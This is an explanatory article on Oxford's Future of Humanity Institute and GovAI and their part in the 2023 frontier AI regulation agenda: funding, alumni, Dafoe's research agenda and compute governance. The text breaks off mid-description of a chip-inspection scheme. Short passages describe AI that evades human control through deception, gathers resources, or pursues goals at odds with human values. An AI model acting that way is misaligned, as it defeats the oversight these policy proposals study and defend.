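# Oxford's AI governance researchers and the 2023 agenda for regulating frontier AI

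## What was proposed in 2023, and who the Oxford researchers were

In 2023, politicians, companies and researchers in the United States and Britain debated special rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The proposals that make up the 2023 frontier regulation agenda included safety standards for developers, duties to report new models to government, tests for dangerous capabilities, and licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model.

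Several people who worked on these proposals had spent time at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a small research group that began at the University of Oxford in 2018. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) set out the case for such rules. Four of its 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation. Others worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. By then the head of OpenAI had suggested licensing to the US Senate, and the British government had raised the possibility of compulsory reporting. So it is an open question whether the Oxford group originated the agenda, carried it into government, or put into words what others already wanted.

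### Rules for models and rules for uses

Most of the debate concerned foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), written at Stanford University, introduced the term for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Developers typically start by training the model on a very large body of text with a simple task, such as predicting a missing word. The text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it by hand, and developers can keep adding data and computing power. A company can then adapt the model to a particular job, for example by training it a little further on examples from that job (fine-tuning). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could handle many tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do.

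This breadth makes the consequences hard to foresee. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that some abilities emerge that no one designed or expected, and that a flaw in one model passes to every product other companies build on it. They also thought the social effects of a specific system with specific users were easier to reason about than those of a model that might end up in any number of products.

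Rules on particular uses of AI apply to specific systems. An employer that sifts job applications with AI must obey discrimination law, a police force that matches faces must respect limits on surveillance, and a company that sells software for reading medical scans answers to the medical devices regulator. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy plans), favoured such rules. Ministers reasoned that using a chatbot to summarise a long article poses very different risks from using the same technology to give medical advice. They also feared that giving developers too much responsibility for the many ways third parties might use a model would hamper innovation. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, gave US senators similar advice in May 2023, at a hearing whose transcript the Senate Judiciary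 Committee published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). She wanted the strongest rules for the uses that put people at greatest risk, and no regulation of the technology itself.

Some of the worst uses of AI belong to no sector. Anderljung and colleagues argued that rules for known users in a few safety-critical sectors would miss people such as someone who wants help with a biological weapon. They wanted regulators to step in earlier, because a developer may not know everything its model can do, its safeguards may fail, and others may copy or steal the model. The UK government conceded in its white paper that large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall squarely within any single regulator's remit. Supporters of separate rules therefore wanted duties that start with the developer, before release and in some versions before training.

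The proposals covered developers of frontier AI, which Anderljung and colleagues defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included enabling a non-expert to make new biological or chemical weapons, and evading human control through deception. They did not think that the models in use in mid-2023 had such capabilities, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might. The definition includes models that may turn out to be safe, because a duty to test for a danger has to begin before anyone knows whether the danger is there. It leaves out narrow systems, even lethal ones, such as a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. Anderljung and colleagues preferred targeted rules for tools of that sort,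 since the people who build them intend the harm or can at least foresee it.

A law also needs a criterion that is easier to measure than what a model might be able to do. One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 FLOP as perhaps more than any developer had yet used. They treated compute as a first approximation, because good data and better algorithms can also produce a leading model, and they admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a regulator to apply. A dangerous-capability evaluation can then establish whether a model above the threshold can do something that would enable severe harm. The researchers intended these measures to accompany rules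 on how AI is used, as part of a wider set of policies.

### The events of 2023

The debate followed the success of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Its release in late 2022 set off a race among technology companies, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'*.

- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4, the subject of Guzman (2023), *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*.
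- 29 March: The UK government presents its white paper on AI regulation to Parliament.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies before a Senate Judiciary Committee panel.
- 6 July: Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*.
- 21 July: Seven US companies accept voluntary commitments on AI safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree...* (2023).
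- 30 October: President Joe Biden issues an order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).
- 1 and 2 November: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes.

The British position changed considerably in this time. In March the UK government thought it "premature" to take specific regulatory action on foundation models. Seven months later it hosted a summit on the safe development of frontier AI, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). The United States and China both took part.

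Even in March, however, ministers had not ruled out separate treatment. Their white paper raised the possibility of monitoring the compute used to train large language models, perhaps with statutory reporting for models over a certain size, on the grounds that compute is much easier to assess than data or talent. This was an early official appearance of one piece of the agenda, three months before the July paper came out: compute governance, the use of chips and computing power as the point at which to watch or control AI development. The passage cited evidence from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the white paper elsewhere cited a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark on why governments should monitor AI. The think tank's reply to the consultation, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, welcomed the recognition that foundation models might need different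 rules from sector-specific applications.

In the United States, too, people with quite different views of OpenAI were asking for some form of licensing or testing seven weeks before the July paper. Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee panel that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". He added that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before its release, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the industry, told the same panel that companies were in effect asking the public to trust them. He also wanted safety evaluation before release, but with independent scientists taking part, as in a clinical trial.

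That order of events does not rule out an Oxford influence. Altman did not tell the senators in his opening statement where the licensing idea came from, and two of the July paper's six lead authors, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at his company. The origin of the White House commitments is also unclear. According to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), they included testing security before deployment and sharing information about risks, both close to what the July paper recommends. They came only fifteen days after the paper, probably too soon for publication alone to have produced them. But the paper's authors had held a workshop on a draft, and they included staff from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, three of the seven companies that made the commitments. Any influence could have come through conversations before publication,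 and it could have gone in either direction.

### Who counts as an Oxford researcher

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including threats to its survival. The university closed it in April 2024.

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford working on the international politics of AI, founded GovAI within FHI in 2018. By its own account, GovAI became an independent non-profit in 2021. Its staff study how companies and governments should handle general-purpose AI, focusing mainly on security threats, and train newcomers through fellowships and visitor programmes.

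Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and has been independent since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By July 2022 it had given GovAI nearly $3 million, compared with a little over $770,000 from two other funders, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

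Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many prioritise catastrophic risks from AI. FHI shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Open Philanthropy has funded both the movement and work on AI safety. These ties make it harder to determine who deserves credit for an idea. Two people in different organisations may favour the same rule because one learned it from the other, or because both read the same books and applied to the same funder.

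"Oxford researchers" here means people who worked or trained at FHI or GovAI, including those who had left by 2023. Excluding people who had left would rule out even Dafoe, who moved to DeepMind in 2021. Requiring a university post would also rule out most of GovAI's current staff, since the group left Oxford two years before the July paper. But under this wide definition, a researcher may have spent a year at GovAI and then several at a company, and an idea from the later years may owe little to the earlier one. Meeting the definition is a reason to look for a connection, but the connection still needs evidence.

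The group's boundaries are also unclear. Whittlestone, another of the July paper's lead authors, listed her affiliation as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, not GovAI. Yet GovAI has since listed Hamish Hobbs, the Centre's director of AI policy, among its affiliates. A proposal that reached a British ministry through the Centre might be credited to Oxford, to the Centre, or jointly to a few dozen people who read each other's drafts.

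### Ideas, people and convening

A research group can affect policy by supplying ideas, supplying people, or bringing parties together, and each leaves a different kind of evidence.

Dates, citations and shared wording can help trace the influence of ideas. If a proposal appears first in a GovAI paper and then, in similar terms, in a law, that is decent evidence of influence. It is weaker evidence that the law would have been different without the paper. An official who cites a paper may have wanted a respectable source for a decision already made, and anyone looking for a model of licensing can find one in medicines or aviation.

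GovAI reports that its alumni have gone on to policy roles in government, to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to think tanks that include RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. GovAI has an interest in making its alumni look important, but anyone can check where a person works. It is harder to establish what the person did there. A former GovAI fellow in a ministry might draft a rule or have no say in it. The ministry might also have hired the fellow because ministers had already chosen a policy, in which case the appointment would not explain the policy.

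Bringing parties together is the least visible of the three, because much of it happens in meetings. The July paper is unusual in documenting some of it. Anderljung and colleagues listed convening among the contributions of all six lead authors, and counted taking part in the workshop among the contributions that qualified someone as an author. They cautioned that being listed did not mean that a person endorsed every claim, or that the person's employer endorsed any, though a legislator who saw OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities on one title page could easily take the paper for a consensus. GovAI shared the convening with others, since the six lead authors also included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

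## The Oxford research group and its network, 2005 to 2022

### From human enhancement to artificial intelligence

FHI owed its start to James Martin, a British computing consultant and author who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute, according to *the misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its existence, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director and took on less relevant work to pay the bills. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

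The group's first large project, carried out with European Union funding, examined the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving memory or concentration. AI was not yet the group's main subject. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a New York Times bestseller.

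In this literature, a superintelligence is an AI vastly better than people at all important tasks. FHI's researchers formalised two worries about such systems. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very clever system need not behave well. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with different goals would find many of the same steps useful, such as gathering resources. Dangerous behaviour might therefore be common unless designers took care to prevent it.

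Competition between developers linked these two theses to regulation. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled a race between AI projects that can trade safety for speed, and found that a winner-takes-all prize may push them to hurry. A developer who knows how to build a safe system may therefore still skip the precautions. Sandberg gives a similar reason for FHI's interest in governance: even if there were a complete technical solution to AI safety, people might not use it.

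Dafoe, who turned this interest into a research group, was a political scientist. According to the host of one of his early talks, he was then an assistant professor at Yale who studied the causes of peace and the role of reputation and honour in starting wars. GovAI traces its origins to the Global Politics of AI Research Group, a team that started at Yale in 2016. Dafoe was already a research associate at FHI, and in 2017 he joined it to set up the Governance of AI Program. The founding of GovAI in 2018 was largely a renaming of this programme, which by then had five full-time researchers. It began to call itself the Center for the Governance of AI partly to signal its growth, according to its annual report for that year.

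### Why GovAI left the university, and how FHI ended

Three years later the group left Oxford. GovAI explained in a notice to the effective altruism community that Dafoe had the chance of a senior role at DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he held a dual appointment, and Oxford told the group that he could not. The staff therefore set up a non-profit. They said they had considered this before because it would mean much less administration, and that most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

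GovAI became independent in June 2021, according to the EA Forum, and announced its relaunch that October. Some websites wrongly date its independence to 2023.

Sandberg says instead that GovAI left to escape the restrictions of the Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. The two accounts are compatible. The faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and GovAI, in its annual report for 2021, welcomed its new flexibility in both. But the notice was written at the time and gives a specific trigger, so it is better evidence for why the break came when it did.

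GovAI was not fully independent at first. The Centre for Effective Altruism became its fiscal sponsor, an arrangement in which an established charity gives a project a legal home and handles much of its administration. In its report on 2023, GovAI still planned to leave its sponsor, by then Effective Ventures, and set up its own legal entities in Britain and the United States.

The move to DeepMind drew an immediate objection from a reader of the notice, who pointed out that rules for AI companies could affect Alphabet's share price and asked how a group with a DeepMind employee as co-leader could study such rules freely. GovAI replied that it would continue to work on regulation. It described most of its past policy work as cautious and said that it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It proposed a board on which no single sector, whether industry, government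 or academia, would have a majority, and said that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions. These safeguards address open conflicts, such as those raised by ranking companies on how responsibly they behave, but do less about the choice of research questions, where a conflict is harder to see.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, less than three years after GovAI left. The faculty had announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a short statement on FHI's website cited "increasing administrative headwinds". Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and tells of an administrator who invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university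 had both approved it. Both explanations come from FHI's side of the dispute.

### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe drafted a plan for the new field in July 2017 and released the first full version on 27 August 2018. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, described the problem as one of devising global norms, policies and institutions so that people develop and use advanced AI well. He concentrated on extreme risks and named four:

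- Rulers might use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make a totalitarian state very hard to overthrow.
- AI might upset the military balance and lead to a war between great powers.
- Developers might build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values.
- Competition might force everyone to give up what they value, little by little, in order to keep up.

He divided the subject into three parts and compared them to planning a new city. The technical landscape covers the inputs and constraints, like the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the conflicting motives of those involved, like developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance covers the master plan they might agree on. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, an abstract for a talk by Dafoe at Stanford University, uses almost the same division, but the third part is named "AI governance".

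Dafoe mostly asked questions under each heading, and he told readers not to expect strong advice about what to work on first. Several of the questions relate to regulation.

In the technical part, he asked whether researchers could measure the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power, talent and data. He cited an estimate that the compute behind leading AI systems had been doubling every three and a half months. He also asked how well outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one, since any external oversight depends on that.

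Dafoe's clearest case for regulation is in his discussion of what safety might cost. If preventing catastrophe adds 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a system, the problem is easy. If it adds 10 to 100 per cent, much depends on incentives. Companies may already have good reasons to pay, as bridge builders do, or they may acquire them after a few accidents bring lawsuits and regulation. The second possibility requires accidents small enough to recover from and early enough to learn from. Dafoe thought that the pursuit of profit and power could make developers too impatient to spend two years making a finished system safe while rivals were close behind. If safety more than doubles the cost, the task is like a moon landing without a test launch. The 2023 case for acting before release rests on much the same worry about waiting for the first disaster.

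Only one subsection, "Public Opinion and Regulation", mentions national regulation in its title, and in it Dafoe worried as much about too much regulation as too little. He noted that public feeling had led to bans on genetically modified crops and nuclear energy, and asked what reactions might lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation". Elsewhere he asked which legal tools a state could use to control AI companies, when it might start to treat AI research as a matter of national security, and what would happen if research or assets such as compute were closed off.

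His most developed ideas about oversight concerned international institutions. He described four kinds that might prevent or end an AI arms race, each stronger than the last. The weakest would set common safety standards, which he thought "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". The second would also check compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions, like the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization. The third would be able to enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control the dangerous technology directly, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946. In the part on ideal governance, he went further and considered the possibility that safety might require centralised control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects with the power to shut them down. He also warned of totalitarian capture and asked for the arrangement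 that would infringe least on freedom.

Common safety standards, outside verification and attention to compute, all part of the 2023 agenda, already appear here, but without the detail a ministry would need to draft a bill. Dafoe was thinking mainly about relations between great powers and about systems well beyond those of 2018, whereas the 2023 proposals dealt with what a national regulator should require of a handful of companies. Work on concrete policy came later. In slides for a 2019 conference, Dafoe added "Policy" as a fourth heading and defined it as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term action. GovAI described similar timing in 2021, when it told its critic that most of its work so far had been foundational and that research with concrete advice for policymakers had increased only in the past year or two.

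### Two early outputs: misuse and public opinion

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), with Miles Brundage as first author, followed a workshop that FHI organised in 2017. Its other authors included Helen Toner, Ben Garfinkel, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. They surveyed possible digital attacks (such as automated hacking), physical attacks (such as those using drones) and political attacks (such as propaganda and surveillance). Their findings are forecasts based on expert discussion and invented scenarios. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and therefore more common, to make new ones possible, and to make attacks more precisely targeted and harder to trace. They wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to consider misuse before publishing.

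GovAI counted coverage of the report in more than 50 outlets, including the BBC and the New York Times. The report also gave the group a subject that did not depend on superintelligence. Politicians who doubted that machines would ever escape control could still worry about criminals using capable models. Anderljung and colleagues used a similar example five years later when they wrote about non-experts and biological weapons.

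The second output was a survey of 2,000 Americans, which Baobao Zhang and Dafoe conducted through the polling firm YouGov and published in January 2019. It was meant to be broad, as GovAI noted in its report for that year, and covered automation at work, international cooperation, the importance of different AI problems, and trust in the bodies that might develop or regulate AI. Among respondents, 82 per cent agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Opinion was more divided on developing AI, which 41 per cent supported and 22 per cent opposed.

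The 82 per cent is a weaker result than it looks, because few people would oppose "careful management" of anything, and supporting it does not mean supporting a licence, a test or a regulator. In a follow-up for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Zhang reported overwhelming support for careful management but no agreement on the rules for police facial recognition, social media algorithms or lethal autonomous weapons. Politicians could infer from the survey that AI policy would not be unpopular, but not that voters wanted the particular rules proposed in 2023.

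In the *About us* text included in the survey report, GovAI described itself as an active adviser to governments and industry leaders. It also listed events involving the European Commission, the House of Lords and the US Congress at which its researchers had spoken. Such talks show access but don't establish that the researchers influenced decisions.

### Fellowships, visitors and co-authors

GovAI remained small throughout its time at Oxford. Its core team grew from five researchers in 2018 to seven in 2019 and nine in 2020. It also had 16 affiliates and collaborators in 2019, and 21 a year later. Many of them had jobs elsewhere, which gave the group contacts in companies, universities and think tanks.

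GovAI brought newcomers into the field through fellowships. The first round, in the summer of 2019, drew more than 250 applications for five places. In 2020 GovAI accepted about 5 per cent of applicants, for a total of seven fellows, according to its report for that year. There were 12 fellows in 2022. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes a three-month programme in which fellows worked on a research project, learned about the field and met people working in it. Many were early in their careers, and some were entirely new to the subject. After becoming independent, GovAI added one-year posts for research scholars.

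FHI had its own programmes for new researchers. From 2018 its Research Scholars Programme gave promising young researchers two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme funded Oxford doctoral students whose work was close to FHI's interests.

Visiting posts brought in established academics. Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager, political scientists at American universities, visited in 2019 and became visiting senior research fellows in 2020. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, also visited in 2019 and became an affiliate. The July 2023 paper had six lead authors. Whatever affiliation they listed on it, five of them (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek, Leung and O'Keefe) appear in GovAI's report for 2020 as staff, visitors or affiliates. The sixth, Whittlestone, wrote a chapter on AI with Leung and Anderljung in 2021 for a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks.

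Writing together strengthened these ties, and the group often wrote with people at the companies it studied. An early example is the windfall clause, a proposal that AI companies promise to share a large part of their profits with the world if those profits ever amounted to an extremely large part of the global economy because of AI. By 2020 its six authors included people at OpenAI, the software company GitHub and CSET as well as at GovAI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) described how developers could make their claims about safety easier to check. OpenAI staff led the paper, and nine of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers or affiliates.

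In 2020, the year before he joined DeepMind, Dafoe and several of its researchers wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, about how to build AI systems that can cooperate with people and each other. The paper led to a $15 million foundation for research on the subject, probably the most tangible result of anything GovAI published in this period.

The Oxford group also drew on ideas from outside. In the acknowledgements to his agenda, Dafoe gave special thanks to Amodei, who later became head of Anthropic, and to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. He took the idea of AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution from an essay by Karnofsky, but chose a broader definition of transformative AI. A later proposal that resembles something in the agenda may therefore have come from an earlier conversation in California.

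### Who paid

Until 2016, most of FHI's money came from sources with little connection to effective altruism. According to Sandberg, 60 per cent came from the Oxford Martin School, a university body created with James Martin's gift, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin, and 20 per cent from private donors. Amlin gave £0.9 million for research on whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might all fail together.

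FHI's funding grew much larger after *Superintelligence*. Its researchers won $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under deep uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then became the most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. FHI left a large part of the grant unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limits on hiring.

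GovAI received some of FHI's funding and raised some of its own. By the end of 2018 it had received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and it was working with Zhang on a further grant of $250,000 from a fund for the ethics and governance of AI. The break with Oxford made fundraising urgent, and in 2021 the group raised $3.8 million for the coming years. Its funders that year included Open Philanthropy, the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement. One donor asked to remain anonymous, and GovAI described it only as a non-profit whose own funding came from outside the AI industry.

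This left the group dependent on a small number of donors who already took catastrophic risk seriously. GovAI acknowledged this in its report on 2023, where it named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder to date and said it planned to hire a full-time fundraiser to find others. These figures do not show that a donor dictated any conclusion, but funders can still shape a field by paying for work on some problems and not others.

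### Where ten of them worked by the end of 2022

The table shows posts held by ten people who spent time at FHI or GovAI. A year in brackets is the date of the source showing that the person held the post. The source for Leung's post is her GovAI profile, *Jade Leung*. It gives no dates for her time at OpenAI, but she was there when the July 2023 paper appeared.

| Person | Role at FHI or GovAI | Latest known post up to the end of 2022 | Source |
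|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founder and director of GovAI | DeepMind, senior role; president of GovAI (2021) | GovAI, notice of 2021; GovAI, report for 2021 |
| Jade Leung | Co-founder; head of research and partnerships | OpenAI, governance lead | GovAI, profile |
| Miles Brundage | First author of the misuse report; affiliate | OpenAI (2020) | GovAI, report for 2020 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | First author on the windfall clause; affiliate | OpenAI (2020) | GovAI, report for 2020 |
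| Markus Anderljung | Project manager from 2018 | GovAI, head of policy (2021) | GovAI, report for 2021 |
| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher and doctoral scholar | GovAI, acting director (2021) | GovAI, report for 2021 |
| Helen Toner | Affiliate | CSET (2020) | GovAI, report for 2020 |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Doctoral scholar; affiliate | CSET (2020) | GovAI, report for 2020 |
| Lennart Heim | Winter fellow, then research scholar | GovAI, researcher; left in 2023 or early 2024 | GovAI, report for 2023 |
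| Anne le Roux | FHI staff; helped to found the independent GovAI | GovAI, operations and partnerships; joined Anthropic in early 2023 | GovAI, report for 2023 |

Four of the ten were still at GovAI, four had gone to OpenAI or DeepMind, and two had gone to CSET. None had a permanent government post, although Sandberg mentions that several junior FHI researchers took temporary government assignments. When ministers became interested in frontier AI in 2023, the group's alumni mostly worked at the companies that new rules would cover and the think tanks that would advise on them. Several joined the British government only afterwards.

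A list like this makes the group look more influential than it was, since the ten people on it were chosen because they became prominent. In 2020 alone GovAI had 30 researchers, affiliates and collaborators, not counting that year's fellows, and the list leaves out anyone who left the field or took an obscure job. GovAI chooses its examples in the same way. It called Heim "an advertisement for our talent development efforts", because he arrived with limited experience and became a leading figure in the field within two years. His case shows that such a career was possible, but it is little evidence of what was typical.

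Selective admission also makes the fellowship's effect hard to judge. The first fellowship accepted 2 per cent of its applicants, and a programme that selective will produce successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing, because it picks people who were likely to do well anyway. Measuring what the fellowship added would require comparing the fellows with the applicants whom GovAI narrowly turned down, some of whom may have reached similar posts by another route.

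The word "affiliate" needs the same caution, because in 2021 GovAI expected most of its collaborators to work for other employers, without close supervision from GovAI. Toner and Brundage therefore count as part of the Oxford network even when they worked for CSET and OpenAI, respectively.

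## Governing AI through computing power, 2018 to 2023

Dafoe asked in 2018 whether researchers could measure the inputs to AI progress. Compute proved the easiest to measure, and by 2023 compute governance was the most technically detailed part of the frontier agenda, though much of the detail came from people outside Oxford.

### Why chips looked like a workable point of control

Developers build models from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because they are information, which anyone with a copy can pass on at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and nobody else can use a chip while one person is using its full capacity.

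Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, later drew the case together. They gave four reasons why governments could use chips to watch or control AI development:

- Large training runs are detectable. They need thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can cover several football fields. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a leading AI chip from the American company Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling.
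- Owners can withhold chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and a government can block a sale, as the United States did when it restricted chip exports to China in October 2022.
- Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed. Nobody has an equally good measure of research talent.
- Few firms supply them. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the type that most developers use for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

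Chips also give regulators a chance to act early. Training a leading model takes a large cluster, but a few dozen chips may be enough to run a copy of it. Regulators would struggle to find every copy of a stolen or published model, so Sastry and colleagues agreed with Anderljung and colleagues that rules on how models are used were not enough.

They also warned that someone might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one does not reveal what its chips are computing. Close monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, and control over chips could concentrate power. They suggested leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing any controls regularly. The possible controls they listed ranged from usage reports by cloud companies to a technical lock that would let a risky training run start only if several parties agreed, but they disagreed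 about which were desirable.

The paper had 19 authors. Girish Sastry and four others worked at OpenAI, Lennart Heim and three others worked at GovAI, and four worked at Cambridge. Robert Trager, the former GovAI visitor, was by then at a separate AI governance institute at Oxford.

### How the idea developed

Sastry and colleagues credited Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, with being among the first to see the importance of compute for governance. Hwang concluded in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that hardware production was more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and harder to move out of a government's reach. His paper appeared five months before Dafoe's agenda. He was considering export controls, industrial policy and technical standards, and did not propose a threshold for models.

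Hwang also warned that this form of control might not last. Researchers might find ways to train models with less compute, either by using fewer examples or by reusing what a model had learned on one task for another. Worries about access to chips might encourage companies to look for such methods.

Two years later, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) considered hardware for the narrower purpose of checking developers' claims. Five of them listed FHI as an affiliation. The report recommended that chip designers build security features into AI chips, that at least one AI company measure the compute behind a single project in great detail, and that governments pay for more academic computing so that professors could test companies' claims. It also noted that cloud providers already checked their customers' identities to prevent misuse, and could extend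 these checks to AI. Heim and Janet Egan developed that suggestion into a full proposal in 2023.

Regulating AI through compute requires knowing how fast its use is growing. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates of the training compute used for 123 notable systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with the general improvement of computer chips. After that it doubled about every six months, a hundredfold increase in a little over three years. Dafoe had cited a faster rate in 2018, with compute doubling every three and a half months.

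They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months. They based that estimate on fewer than 20 models, which they selected partly by intuition, and cautioned that the slower growth might be noise.

Heim was the only one of the six authors at GovAI, and he did part of the work during a summer fellowship at Stanford. Jaime Sevilla, the first author, was at the University of Aberdeen. Heim joined a line of research that others had begun, but his later papers on cloud customers and thresholds made him GovAI's main specialist on the subject.

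### How to count training compute

Researchers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words in the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Reading a token and predicting the next one takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

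Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^26, FLOP, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues mentioned in July 2023. The table shows the same calculation for four real models.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
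| Llama 3 8B (Meta, 2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Falcon 180B (Technology Innovation Institute, 2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

The computing power used to train Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two best-known thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the US executive order of 2023.

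Compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 A100s a year. The true number of chips would be higher, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. This method is useful to regulators because a cloud company can apply it without seeing the customer's model or data.

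### Shavit's scheme for catching a forbidden training run

If a regulator trusts a company, the company can simply report its training compute. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) asked how a government could check a company, or another government, that was prepared to cheat. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Shavit was at Harvard, not Oxford, but thanked Heim, Leung and O'Keefe for their advice and later co-wrote the July 2023 paper.

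Shavit's model was nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to find out how a country has used them. Chips pose a similar problem, since a harmless training run and a dangerous one may use identical hardware. The scheme would work as follows:

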